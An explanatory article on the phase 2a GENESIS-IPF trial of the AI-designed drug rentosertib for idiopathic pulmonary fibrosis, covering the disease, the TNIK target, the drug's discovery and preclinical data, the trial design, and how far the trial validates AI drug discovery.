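# The phase 2a trial of rentosertib in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis

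## What are idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, forced vital capacity and a phase 2a trial?

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company, used artificial intelligence to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. GENESIS-IPF, a phase 2a trial in China, tested the drug in 71 patients for 12 weeks, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could, on average, breathe out slightly more air at the end of the trial than at the start, which is unusual because lung capacity normally falls in IPF. The significance of this early gain depends on the usual course of the disease and on how precisely a small trial can measure lung capacity. A phase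 3 trial began in 2026.

### The disease

"Idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown, though researchers suspect a mix of genes and environment. Healthy lungs pass oxygen into the blood through the thin walls of millions of air sacs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes IPF as a disease in which the tissue around those sacs grows thick and stiff, and over time the damage can become permanent scarring. Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) give the leading account of how this happens in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The lining of the lung is injured repeatedly and doesn't heal properly. Cells called fibroblasts, which normally help mend tissue, turn into a more active form and lay down too much collagen and other scaffolding between the cells. The lung becomes less elastic, and oxygen crosses into the blood less easily. Patients get short of breath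 and cough, and their lungs can eventually fail.

IPF is rare, but estimates of its incidence vary. Novara and colleagues give 3 to 9 new cases per 100,000 people a year in Europe and North America, with apparently lower rates in Asia and South America. In the United States, that would mean roughly 10,000 to 31,000 new cases a year, but BioSpace's *Boehringer Ingelheim Breaks Decade-Long Approval Drought in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* puts the number at 30,000 to 40,000. Estimates of how many Americans are living with the disease agree more closely. United Therapeutics (2026), which has its own candidate drug for IPF, estimates at least 100,000. The disease seldom appears before age 50, and doctors diagnose it most often in people between 60 and 70.

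The average patient lives three to five years after diagnosis, according to European Medical Journal's *Targeted Therapy for Interstitial Lung Disease and the Role of Nerandomilast*, a conference summary that the drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim paid for. Pinching (2026), in *Jascayd gains UK licence for treatment of pulmonary fibrosis*, gives a five-year survival rate of 45.6%, which fits the upper end of that range. Scarring progresses slowly for years in some patients and quickly in others, and many have an acute exacerbation, a sudden and often fatal worsening.

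### Forced vital capacity

Forced vital capacity (FVC) is the volume of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath in. Stiff lungs take in less air, so FVC falls as the scarring spreads. In spirometry, the test that measures FVC, the patient breathes in fully, then blows into a mouthpiece as hard and as long as possible while a machine records the flow. Doctors report the result in millilitres or as "percent predicted", the percentage of the volume expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

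Forced vital capacity depends on effort and technique as well as on the lungs. A patient who doesn't quite fill the lungs, stops early because of a cough, or has a chest infection will get a lower reading even if the scarring hasn't changed. A different technician or machine can also shift the reading. To reduce some of this variation, technicians ask for at least three good blows and keep the largest. Under the standard shared by American and European lung specialists, the two largest should agree within 150 mL. Readings taken weeks apart have more reasons to differ than blows taken minutes apart in the same room.

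For comparison, the best recent figures on how much forced vital capacity patients lose come from people on placebo (a dummy treatment) in FIBRONEER-IPF, a phase 3 trial of a newer drug, nerandomilast. The 87 of them who took no other drug for their scarring lost an average of 148.7 mL in 52 weeks, according to European Medical Journal. This is about as close as modern data get to untreated IPF, although these patients had somewhat milder disease than the rest of the trial. The whole placebo group, most of whom were taking an older drug, lost 183.5 mL in the same time. By week 76, the average loss had reached 262.4 mL, according to Oldham, Azuma and colleagues (2026) in *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

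If the decline is steady, these yearly figures imply a loss of roughly 35 to 40 mL over 12 weeks. A single patient's reading can easily change by more than that for reasons unrelated to IPF. Averaging over many patients cancels much of this variation, but with only a few patients a good deal of it remains.

Justin Oldham, a lung specialist who helped to run FIBRONEER-IPF, called death "probably the best hard measure we have in the field" in an interview, AJMC's *Nerandomilast a "No-Brainer" for First-Line Pulmonary Fibrosis Therapy* (2025). But deaths accumulate too slowly to be useful in a small, short trial. In FIBRONEER-IPF, 10.7% of the placebo group died over an average of about 16 months. At that rate, a 12-week trial of 71 patients would have about one death, too few to show whether a drug works. Researchers can measure FVC in nearly every patient at every visit. American and European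 regulators also accept it, and judged nerandomilast on trials whose main measure was change in FVC over a year.

But FVC is still a proxy for what patients care about, and a drug can affect one without the other. Nerandomilast slowed the fall in FVC, but Oldham and colleagues found no effect on the combined measure of acute exacerbation, hospital admission for a lung problem, or death. When United Therapeutics combined its two phase 3 trials of inhaled treprostinil, it found benefits for both FVC and the risk of clinical worsening. So a drug that preserves FVC may well help people live longer or stay out of hospital, but a trial has to measure those outcomes separately.

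### The drugs that patients can already take

For about a decade, patients had two antifibrotics, which are drugs that slow lung scarring. Nintedanib blocks the receptors through which several growth factors cause fibroblasts to multiply and move. Pirfenidone reduces the production of collagen and of some of the signalling proteins that drive scarring. The FDA approved both drugs in 2014, according to *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF* (McCrear, 2026).

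Both drugs slow the loss of lung function, but neither cures the disease, and patients who take them continue to get worse. Nausea, diarrhoea and loss of appetite are common side effects, and liver tests sometimes come back abnormal. In one trial of nintedanib for related scarring diseases, almost half of the patients on the drug had to reduce or pause their dose, compared with 15% on placebo. The alternative is a lung transplant, which doctors consider only for patients they expect to live longer with one than without.

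Nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast are all approved for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Nerandomilast (brand name Jascayd) is a twice-daily pill from Boehringer Ingelheim that blocks PDE4B, an enzyme involved in both inflammation and scarring. Many reports on rentosertib and some medical papers still name only the other two drugs, as Novara and colleagues did in June 2026, eight months after nerandomilast was approved.

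The United States approved nerandomilast (Jascayd) for IPF on 7 October 2025, according to the Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation's *FDA approves nerandomilast for Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). China, where the rentosertib trial took place, approved it about two weeks later, as The Pharma Letter's *Boehringer’s Jascayd follows up US approval with Chinese nod* (2025) reported on 22 October. Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced Japan's approval on 18 May 2026 and listed the United Arab Emirates among the countries that had already approved the drug. Britain followed on 8 July, according to The Pharma Letter's *MHRA nod for Jascayd in IPF and PPF* (2026), and the European Union on 15 July, according to *Jascayd*, the European Medicines Agency's public summary of the drug.

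Inhaled treprostinil (Tyvaso) is not yet approved for IPF. American doctors already prescribe it for some kinds of high blood pressure in the lungs, and United Therapeutics has applied to add IPF. The company announced on 2 September 2026 that the FDA had accepted the application for review, and it expects the review to finish in late April 2027. As of early December 2026, American patients have three approved drugs for IPF, all of them pills.

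Patients in a trial of a new drug may keep taking an antifibrotic, which is then called background therapy. For these patients, the trial compares the new drug plus the antifibrotic with the antifibrotic alone.

### Trial phases and what the terms mean

Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe enough to study further and measure how the body absorbs and clears it. They often enroll only a few dozen volunteers, who are usually healthy.

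Phase 2 trials test the drug in people who have the disease, and drug developers often split this phase in two. A phase 2a trial is a small, short trial used to check whether patients tolerate the drug, often at several doses, and to look for early signs that it works. A phase 2b trial is larger and is used to find the best dose and estimate the benefit well enough to plan phase 3. Phase 3 trials are meant to confirm the benefit in many more patients, over a longer time, on a measure that regulators will accept. FIBRONEER-IPF, with 1,177 patients and a main result at one year, is a typical phase 3 trial for IPF.

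These labels are conventions, and some trials combine two phases. Novara and colleagues describe a phase 2/3 trial of sufenidone, a relative of pirfenidone. Its investigators plan to assign 210 people to two active-treatment groups or placebo, use the 26-week results to choose a dose, and then go on to a 52-week treatment period. Usually, though, a good phase 2a result is a reason to run a bigger trial, and regulators would rarely approve a drug for a disease like IPF on that evidence alone.

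Most of the other terms describe ways to avoid being misled by a trial's results. **Randomisation** means that chance decides which treatment each patient gets. The patients on one treatment form an **arm** of the trial. FIBRONEER-IPF shows why randomisation matters. Some patients in its placebo arm were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, but nobody had randomised them to those older drugs, so the groups differed from the start. Over a year, patients on nintedanib lost 191.6 mL of FVC and those on pirfenidone lost 197.0 mL, while those on neither drug lost only 148.7 mL. It is more likely that the patients on the drugs had more advanced disease to begin with than that the drugs made IPF worse. Randomisation leaves such differences to chance, and they tend to even out as the number of patients grows. Trial designers can also balance the arms on a trait they know matters, as FIBRONEER-IPF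 did with background therapy.

A **placebo** is a dummy treatment that looks like the real one. In a **double-blind** trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know which treatment each patient is getting. Blinding matters a lot for FVC because the result depends on the patient's effort. If they believe the drug is working, patients may blow harder and technicians may coach them more forcefully.

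The **primary endpoint** is the measure that the investigators name in advance as the trial's main test. **Secondary endpoints** are the other measures they plan to look at. If a trial measures twenty things, at least one will probably look good by chance, and naming the main one in advance stops anyone from choosing it after seeing the results. In a phase 2a trial, the primary endpoint is often safety, and the secondary endpoints measure any effect on the disease.

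Any result from one trial is an estimate, and a second trial with different patients would give a different number. A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. People often read it as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside this particular range, which isn't strictly correct but is a useful approximation. In the combined treprostinil trials, the difference in forced vital capacity after a year was 111.8 mL in favor of the drug over placebo, with an interval from 79.7 to 144.0 mL. The whole range is well above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

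A confidence interval that includes "no difference" doesn't settle whether the drug has an effect. For deaths, trials often report a hazard ratio, which is the risk of dying at any given time on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so 1 means no difference. In FIBRONEER-IPF, the hazard ratio for the higher dose of nerandomilast was 0.66, or about a one-third lower risk of dying, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many patients.

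## How was rentosertib found, and what did AI do?

The fullest account of rentosertib's discovery is *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), which covers the work from the choice of target to the first trials in healthy volunteers. The paper comes from Insilico Medicine, the company that made the drug, and uses the drug's earlier name, INS018_055. Its first and last authors, Feng Ren and Alex Zhavoronkov, run the company. Insilico used two programs, PandaOmics to rank genes as possible drug targets and Chemistry42 to generate structures for molecules that might act on the chosen target. People set the limits of both searches and made several of the decisions in between.

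### Choosing the target

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on in the body, usually a protein. Insilico's scientists gave the PandaOmics software 15 public datasets on IPF, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood. Such data show which genes are unusually active or inactive in patients. The software combined the datasets with maps of how proteins interact and with text from research papers, clinical trials and grant applications.

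PandaOmics then gave each gene several scores. The expression score reflects how much the gene's own activity changes in the disease, and the network scores reflect changes among the proteins around it. Causal inference traces the changed genes back to the proteins that switch them on and off, and then to whatever might control those proteins. Other scores come from machine learning. One method starts at IPF, takes random steps through a network of genes, diseases and other items, and records which genes it tends to reach. Another, matrix factorisation, predicts missing links between genes and diseases from patterns in the known ones.

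The developers tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is a sensible test, but it measures how well the software predicts which targets the industry will pursue, and many of those never lead to a drug that works.

The final ranking depended heavily on settings that people chose. The team restricted the search to kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. They also filtered for novelty, which is partly why the target they found was new, and for proteins that a small molecule could plausibly block. TNIK ranked first among the five leading candidates under these settings, not among all genes. Ren and colleagues report no laboratory tests of the other four, so it's impossible to tell whether TNIK was a better target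 than they were.

The team also looked at a separate dataset of gene activity in individual cells from 32 lungs with IPF and 28 without. TNIK was more active in three types of cell in the diseased lungs, including myofibroblasts, the activated fibroblasts that lay down scar tissue. This links TNIK to the disease but doesn't show that TNIK helps cause the scarring, because scarring can also make a gene more active.

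Insilico's later accounts give ageing a larger role than the 2024 paper does. The company's article about the patient trial, Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, describes a search that included "aging clocks", models that estimate a person's age from a biological sample. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the phase 3 trial, Zhavoronkov said the programme had begun with a hypothesis about ageing. In the 2024 paper, the ranking comes from data on fibrosis, and the link to ageing is a separate finding that agrees with it.

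### What TNIK does

TNIK stands for TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase, after two proteins it binds. It matters for scarring because it takes part in two pathways, chains of signals that run from a cell's surface to its genes.

One pathway starts with TGF-β, a signalling protein that is a major driver of scarring. TGF-β attaches to a receptor on the cell's surface, and that receptor activates a second one, TGFBR1. TGFBR1 adds phosphate groups to two proteins inside the cell, SMAD2 and SMAD3. These join a third protein, SMAD4, and move into the nucleus, where they turn on genes. This signal turns fibroblasts into myofibroblasts. It can also cause cells from the lining of the lung to detach from neighbouring cells and start to behave more like fibroblasts.

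In the other pathway, Wnt, a protein called β-catenin enters the nucleus and binds to TCF4, which controls a set of genes. According to the review *Structural Insight into TNIK Inhibition*, TNIK binds to both proteins and adds a phosphate group to TCF4, a step the cell needs to turn those genes on. TGF-β can also activate some of these genes, so blocking TNIK should weaken both the last stage of Wnt signaling and part of the response to TGF-β.

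TNIK's direct effect on the TGF-β pathway is less clear. In *Pharmacological blockage of transforming growth factor-β signalling*, Sugano, Masuda and colleagues (2020) treated lung cancer cells with the TNIK inhibitor NCB-0846. The cells made less TGFBR1, and phosphate groups were no longer added to SMAD2 and SMAD3. But they also cite work by Kaneko and colleagues in which TNIK added phosphate to a different part of the SMAD proteins, making them bind the receptor less well. If that were TNIK's main effect, blocking TNIK would strengthen the TGF-β signal. In experiments, TNIK inhibitors have weakened the signal overall, though researchers don't fully understand why.

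### How new was the target?

Fu and colleagues first described TNIK in 1999, according to *TNIK regulation of interferon signaling and endothelial cell response to virus infection*. It later became a target for cancer drugs because of its role in the Wnt pathway, which is overactive in many bowel cancers. Masuda and colleagues (2016) developed one such drug, NCB-0846, and reported in *TNIK inhibition abrogates colorectal cancer stemness* that it acted against tumours in laboratory experiments.

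A connection between TNIK and scarring had also been published. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Aminothiazole KY-05009 with Potential to Inhibit Traf2- and Nck-Interacting Kinase*, gave another TNIK inhibitor to lung cancer cells exposed to TGF-β. The inhibitor weakened both the SMAD and the Wnt signals and largely prevented the cells from changing type. They were studying how cancer spreads, but they named fibrosis as another condition that such drugs might treat.

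Insilico says the project took 30 months to reach clinical testing, which puts its start at around 2019. By then, a specialist could have made the case for TNIK from published work, which PandaOmics also draws on. Another group identified TNIK without this software. The group silenced genes in cells one by one, found that TNIK affected how the cells handled collagen, and then used NCB-0846 to reduce liver scarring in mice. Ren and colleagues cite the liver result as support for their own.

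So the claim that TNIK is a new target holds for IPF. Ren and colleagues say that nobody had studied it as a treatment target for the disease, and according to Insilico, rentosertib is the first drug designed to block TNIK that has reached clinical trials. PandaOmics identified a known protein, already linked to scarring, as worth developing a drug against. That may be valuable, but it is a smaller achievement than discovering the protein's links to scarring.

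### Designing the molecule

The design work began from crystal structures, which show where a protein's atoms sit, of the working part of TNIK. Earlier cancer research had produced these structures. Kinases take their phosphate groups from a small molecule called ATP, which fits into a pocket in the enzyme. A drug that fills the pocket keeps ATP out and stops the enzyme from working. But hundreds of other kinases have a similar pocket, so it is difficult to design a drug that blocks TNIK without also blocking them.

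Insilico's scientists set two requirements for the new molecule's shape. It had to form a hydrogen bond with Cys108, an amino acid in the pocket, as earlier TNIK inhibitors do. It also had to place a water-repelling group in a cavity at the back of the pocket, near another amino acid, Met105. Such cavities vary more from one kinase to another, so a molecule that fills this one is less likely to block the wrong enzymes.

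Chemistry42 then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures, and scored each structure on how well it fitted the pocket and the two requirements. It marked structures down if they were hard to make or if their size, solubility in fat or other properties fell outside preset ranges. The models shared their structures and scores during the process, so a good structure from one could guide the others.

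The team chose some of these structures, made them, and measured how well they blocked TNIK. Ren and colleagues don't say how many compounds they made, but Insilico says its programmes typically make and test 60 to 200. The early compounds blocked TNIK strongly but would have made poor medicines. Liver preparations broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved in water, and they interfered with the liver enzymes that clear many other drugs. Further rounds of design to fix these faults led to rentosertib. For the chemistry behind this class of molecules, Insilico points to a separate paper in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, which describes "structure-guided medicinal chemistry". This suggests that chemists, as well as the software, played a substantial role.

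Rentosertib halves TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar (nM). Laboratories usually measure a drug's strength this way, and a lower concentration means a stronger drug. The team screened rentosertib against 430 kinases at a much higher concentration and followed up the 42 it blocked most. TNIK was the most sensitive, but rentosertib also blocked several others at concentrations below 1,000 nM, including TGFBR1, the receptor that passes on the TGF-β signal.

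Ren and colleagues present this as an advantage, since several of these kinases help to drive scarring, but it also makes the drug's effects harder to trace to TNIK. The best evidence that TNIK matters comes from an experiment without the drug, in which the team used genetic material to reduce TNIK in lung cancer cells. The cells then responded less to TGF-β, and their gene activity changed in much the same way as with rentosertib. TNIK probably accounts for at least part of what the drug does, but a good result in patients would be stronger evidence that rentosertib works than that TNIK is the right target.

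### Tests in cells and animals

The team took fibroblasts from three people with IPF and three healthy donors, exposed them to TGF-β, and measured a protein that marks their change into myofibroblasts. Rentosertib halved the response at 50 to 79 nM in the patients' cells and at 79 to 320 nM in the healthy donors' cells. In a related test on airway-lining cells from three patients, the corresponding concentrations were 250 to 400 nM for rentosertib and 1,600 to 7,900 nM for nintedanib. Rentosertib became toxic to a standard line of lung fibroblasts only at about 84,000 nM, so its effect on scarring was not just due to killing cells.

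Contract laboratories ran the animal studies. In the main one, researchers put bleomycin, a cancer drug that damages the lungs, into the windpipes of eight-week-old mice. A week later, they began giving some of the mice rentosertib by mouth twice a day. At 3 mg per kg of body weight, the scarred area was more than 50% smaller than in untreated mice, and at 10 and 30 mg per kg it was more than 75% smaller. Nintedanib worked about as well, and the study found no clear difference between the two drugs.

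In another mouse experiment, rentosertib and pirfenidone, at doses chosen to be too weak to work fully, reduced scarring more together than either did alone. This matters because many patients would take rentosertib on top of an existing antifibrotic. Rats that inhaled rentosertib had a higher FVC than untreated rats at all four doses, and less scarring at the two highest. The drug also reduced scarring in the kidneys of mice and, as an ointment, in the skin of rats.

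All the lung-scarring experiments in the 2024 paper used bleomycin, which causes a sudden injury in young animals. IPF develops over years in older people, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier targets for the disease failed to produce effective treatments. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*, a study from outside the company, adds some support for TNIK as a target. It reports that KY-05009, the inhibitor that Kim and colleagues had tested, reduced lung damage in mice scarred with radiation. KY-05009 is a different molecule from rentosertib, and radiation injures the lungs differently from bleomycin, but this evidence again comes only from mice.

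### The first human doses

The first people to receive rentosertib were healthy volunteers in Australia, who were given 100 micrograms by intravenous injection. This "phase 0" study examined how the body handles the drug, using a dose far too small to treat anyone. The main phase 1 trial, NCT05154240, began in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 21 February 2022. Its registry entry, *A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055* (2021), lists 78 healthy participants and an age range of 18 to 55.

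In the first part of the trial, 40 people took a single dose of 10, 30, 60, 90 or 120 mg, or a placebo. In the second, 24 people took 30, 60 or 120 mg, or a placebo, once a day for seven days. In both parts, three people received the drug for every one on placebo. The published numbers for the two parts add up to 64 people, not 78, and the registry lists ten days of repeated dosing, while Ren and colleagues report seven.

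Drug levels in the blood peaked one to two hours after a dose on an empty stomach. After a week of daily doses, the half-life (the time the level takes to fall by half) was about 9 to 12 hours. At that rate, roughly a fifth of a dose is left when the next is due, which fits the finding that the drug didn't build up over the week. Total exposure rose in proportion to the dose. In people who took 90 mg after a high-fat meal, the peak was 37% lower than on an empty stomach, but total exposure was only about 14% lower.

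The Chinese trial, CTR20221542, tested single doses of 30, 60 and 120 mg, then 30, 60 and 90 mg twice a day for a week. Its highest daily total was 180 mg, three times the 60 mg that later looked best in patients. Blood levels were similar to those in the New Zealand trial, except that exposure rose slightly more than expected between 60 and 120 mg.

Most side effects in the two trials were mild and had gone by the end. They included headache, inflamed veins and traces of blood in the stool. Ren and colleagues list flu-like illness separately. It affected one person on the drug in New Zealand, and five on the drug and two on placebo in China, where the trial coincided with a wave of COVID-19. The investigators judged the cases in China unrelated to the study. These results were good enough to justify a trial in patients, but they came from people who took the drug for about a week, and those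 in New Zealand were all 55 or younger. Patients with IPF are usually older and would need to take it for years.

### Does the patient trial validate AI drug discovery?

In Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Zhavoronkov called the phase 2a trial "one of the first real-world validations" of a fully AI-driven process. Buntz (2025) went further in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, describing a molecule and target that came "entirely" from generative AI.

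"Entirely" is too strong. Much of the target search used network analysis and other non-generative methods, and people chose the disease, the class of protein, the filters, the binding pocket and the compounds to make. The law firm Steptoe, in *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*, points out that Insilico's two patents on the drug name only human inventors. But this is weak evidence about who did what, because a US court ruled in 2022 that only people can be inventors.

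Even if the software had done everything, the trial would be poor evidence about the method, because it compared people who took rentosertib with people who took a placebo. The patients would have fared the same if a chemist had drawn the molecule by hand. A test of the method would need to compare many drug programmes that used AI with many similar ones that didn't, for long enough to see which group produced more working drugs. Rentosertib is a single case with no comparison programme. It is also the most advanced of the more than 40 programmes that PharmaVoice counts at Insilico, so it is likely to look better than the group as a whole. For the same reasons, a failure in phase 3 wouldn't show that AI is useless for finding drugs.

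Niazi (2026), in *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, takes a more favourable view, treating rentosertib's progress into patients as support for AI-assisted target selection and design, at least for a "well-characterized target". But Niazi also warns that public information generally can't show whether a particular modelling choice made a drug succeed or fail, and this applies to rentosertib. The programme does show that a team relying heavily on this software could produce a new molecule fit to test in patients, and that the molecule did well enough to go into phase 3.

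Insilico replies that rentosertib is "no longer only a speed story". Zhavoronkov argues that it shows AI can originate new targets and new molecules, whereas much of the field has used AI to improve on drugs for known targets. The molecule and the use of TNIK as a target in IPF are certainly new, but that was clear before any patient took the drug, so the trial adds no evidence of novelty. Drug developers most need to know whether targets chosen this way succeed more often than others, and one programme can't show that.

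Rentosertib took about 18 months to go from the discovery of its target to the choice of a drug candidate. Insilico says its programmes now average 12 to 18 months, against 2.5 to 4 years for traditional drug discovery. By that comparison, rentosertib would have saved one to two and a half years, but the traditional figure is a general industry range, not one for similar programmes. The clinical work has taken much longer than the discovery, with almost four and a half years between the first dose in New Zealand and the announcement of phase 3 in July 2026.

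By that date, Insilico had nominated 31 drug candidates. Thirteen had clearance for human trials, eight were in phase 1, and only rentosertib had reached phase 3. The best-known count for the whole field, a survey by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 more often than the historical average. Niazi cautions that the sample was small, that many of the data came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" could mean AI had helped with anything from one step to all of them. Passing phase 1 is also weak evidence that a drug works, and results from phase 2 were still coming in. Niazi also noted in May 2026 that the leading AI companies' cancer programmes, where much of the field's effort has gone, had not yet produced an approved drug.

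## How was the trial designed, and who took part?

GENESIS-IPF compared three dosing schedules of rentosertib with a placebo in people with IPF. Xu Zuojun's team at Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH) led the trial, and Insilico Medicine sponsored it. Doctors screened 128 people and randomised 71 to one of four arms. All participants took capsules for up to 12 weeks.

| Arm | Total drug per day | Patients |
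|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib 30 mg once daily | 30 mg | 18 |
| Rentosertib 30 mg twice daily | 60 mg | 18 |
| Rentosertib 60 mg once daily | 60 mg | 18 |
| Placebo once or twice daily | none | 17 |

### Doses and blinding

Patients in two of the arms took the same amount of drug per day, either as 30 mg twice daily or as 60 mg once daily. The trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* (2023), labels the first "low dose" and the second "high dose", but these labels are accurate only for each single dose. In the New Zealand phase 1 trial, total exposure rose in proportion to the dose, so patients in these two arms should have had about the same exposure over a day.

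The level of drug in the blood swings more with 60 mg once a day than with 30 mg twice a day. With a half-life of 10 hours, and ignoring the time the drug takes to be absorbed, the once-daily dose gives a peak about 40% higher and a lowest level about 40% lower. If rentosertib's effect depends on total exposure, patients in the two arms should do about equally well. A large gap between the arms would mean either that the peaks matter or that chance strongly affected the results.

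The trial was double-blind. Patients on placebo took capsules either once or twice a day, presumably to match the drug arms. If patients on rentosertib followed the schedules in the table, someone taking capsules twice a day could tell they weren't in the 60 mg once-daily arm, but not whether they were on drug or placebo. So the blinding protects the comparison with placebo better than it protects the comparison between schedules.

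ClinicalTrials.gov has a separate blinding category for the people who assess outcomes, and this trial's entry doesn't include it. This could matter for FVC, because a technician coaches the patient through the test. But the technician would normally learn a patient's treatment from the investigators, who didn't know it.

### Who could join

Patients had to be at least 40 years old and have a diagnosis of IPF that met international guidelines. Their condition had to be stable and their FVC at least 40% of the predicted value, which allowed people with quite advanced disease to take part. The entry sets no upper limit on FVC.

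Patients also had to meet limits on two other lung tests. One measures diffusing capacity (DLCO), which is how easily gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The patient breathes in a trace of carbon monoxide, and a machine measures how much the body takes up. Patients needed a result between 25% and 80% of the predicted value, corrected for haemoglobin. The upper limit excluded people whose lungs still exchanged gas almost normally, and the lower limit excluded the most severely ill.

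The other test measures the share of the FVC that a patient can blow out in the first second, which had to be above 70%. Diseases that narrow the airways, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, lower this share because air leaves slowly. Scarred lungs are small and stiff but usually empty quickly, so the rule helps to select people whose main problem is scarring.

The trial excluded anyone who had had an acute exacerbation in the four months before the first visit or during screening. It also excluded people with abnormal electrocardiograms, women who were pregnant or breastfeeding, and people who wouldn't abstain from smoking from three months before screening until the end of the trial. Patients could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone if they had been on a stable regimen for more than eight weeks. This requirement matters because an antifibrotic started just before the trial could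 change a patient's FVC during it.

The published criteria don't require a recent decline in FVC. Some patients with IPF have a stable FVC for months without new treatment, so a trial that admits them needs a placebo arm to show how much decline to expect without the drug.

### Were the arms alike?

Neither the ClinicalTrials.gov entry nor PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), the lead hospital's statement, gives the age, sex, starting FVC or background therapy of the patients in each arm. These details matter a lot in a trial this small. If half of all the patients were taking an antifibrotic and patients were assigned to arms purely by chance, antifibrotic use would differ by at least 20 percentage points between the 60 mg once-daily arm and the placebo arm nearly a quarter of the time.

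Trial designers can prevent this by randomising patients who take an antifibrotic separately from those who don't. In an earlier trial of nerandomilast (then called BI 1015550), which also lasted 12 weeks, investigators separated patients by background therapy, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *BI 1015550 Slows IPF Lung Function Decline in Phase 2 Clinical Trial*. The ClinicalTrials.gov entry for GENESIS-IPF describes the trial as randomised but doesn't mention separating patients this way.

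### Sites and dates

Reports of the number of hospitals range from 21 to 29. Insilico's caption to *Patient enrollment completed in a Phase IIa study (NCT05938920) in China* gave 29 centres when enrolment closed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which republishes registry entries, lists 24 locations. PUMCH gives 22, and Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements in midstage lung disease* gives 21, as do other news reports of the first results. The most likely explanation is that some hospitals opened for the trial but never enrolled anyone.

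The 21 or 22 hospitals averaged a little over three patients each, fewer than the number of arms. At least some hospitals therefore couldn't have had a patient in every arm, and differences between the hospitals' machines and technicians would add noise to the FVC results.

Sources also differ on the start date. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the Chinese study launched in April 2023, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov gives 19 June. Both could be right if the trial opened in April and the first patient joined in June. ClinicalTrials.gov posted the entry on 11 July, about three weeks after the start date it lists.

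The last patients finished in August 2024. The trial ended on 8 August, according to a later copy of the registry entry, so anyone who completed 12 weeks of treatment must have started by the middle of May. Clinical Trials Arena's report that enrolment ran until August therefore can't be correct.

Insilico also ran a separate trial in the United States with an almost identical title and a target of 60 participants. Shapiro reported in *Clinical studies of oral IPF treatment INS018_055 advancing in US, China* that the US trial was still recruiting when the Chinese trial was fully enrolled. All 71 patients in GENESIS-IPF came from the Chinese trial.

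### What the investigators measured, and when

Patients were screened at visit 1, took their first dose at visit 2 (day 1), and finished treatment at visit 6 (week 12). The registry doesn't give dates for the three visits in between, but patients filled in a cough questionnaire at weeks 4 and 8, so two of the visits were probably then.

The primary endpoint was the percentage of patients who had at least one treatment-emergent adverse event between day 1 and week 12. These events include any medical problem that begins or worsens after the first dose, even a cold. A patient with one mild headache adds as much to the percentage as a patient with severe liver damage. The registry lists no percentage at which the drug would pass or fail. Judging the drug's safety requires looking at which events occurred and how serious they were.

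Many of the secondary endpoints concern how the body handles the drug. The investigators measured rentosertib and two of its breakdown products in blood taken after the first and last doses. From these measurements they could work out the peak level, total exposure, half-life and how much the drug built up over 12 weeks. The phase 1 trials had followed daily dosing for only about a week, in healthy people.

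The other secondary endpoints look for an effect on the disease:

| Measure | What it captures | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| FVC, in mL and as percent predicted | Lung volume | Day 1 to week 12 |
| DLCO, as percent predicted | Passage of gas into the blood | Day 1 to week 12 |
| Leicester Cough Questionnaire | Effect of cough on daily life | Start, then weeks 4, 8 and 12 |
| Six-minute walk distance | Ability to exercise | Start to week 12 |
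| Acute exacerbations | Number, and days in hospital for them | Throughout |

### Why the choice of primary endpoint matters

The primary endpoint of GENESIS-IPF is about safety, so meeting it is not evidence that rentosertib works. The results on FVC, cough and walking are supporting evidence that can justify a larger trial, but that trial would be needed to confirm them.

One reason is the number of possible comparisons. The registry lists FVC in four forms: a "relative change" in mL (probably meaning the absolute change), a percentage change, and both the absolute and the relative change in percent predicted. DLCO, cough, walking distance and two measures of exacerbations bring the total to nine measures, so comparing each of the three drug arms with placebo gives 27 comparisons. If the drug had no effect and the comparisons were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive,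 the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

The real chance is lower because the measures overlap. A patient whose FVC rises in millilitres will nearly always have a rise in percent predicted too. Most specialists would also have picked FVC in advance, so a good result on it deserves more weight than a good result on, say, walking distance alone. But the registry entry doesn't rank the secondary endpoints or name one dose as the main comparison. In the 12-week nerandomilast trial, change in FVC was the primary endpoint and safety was secondary.

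A safety endpoint also lets a sponsor choose the number of patients without calculating how many are needed to compare FVC reliably. Arms of 17 or 18 patients could be large enough to detect common side effects but too small for that comparison.

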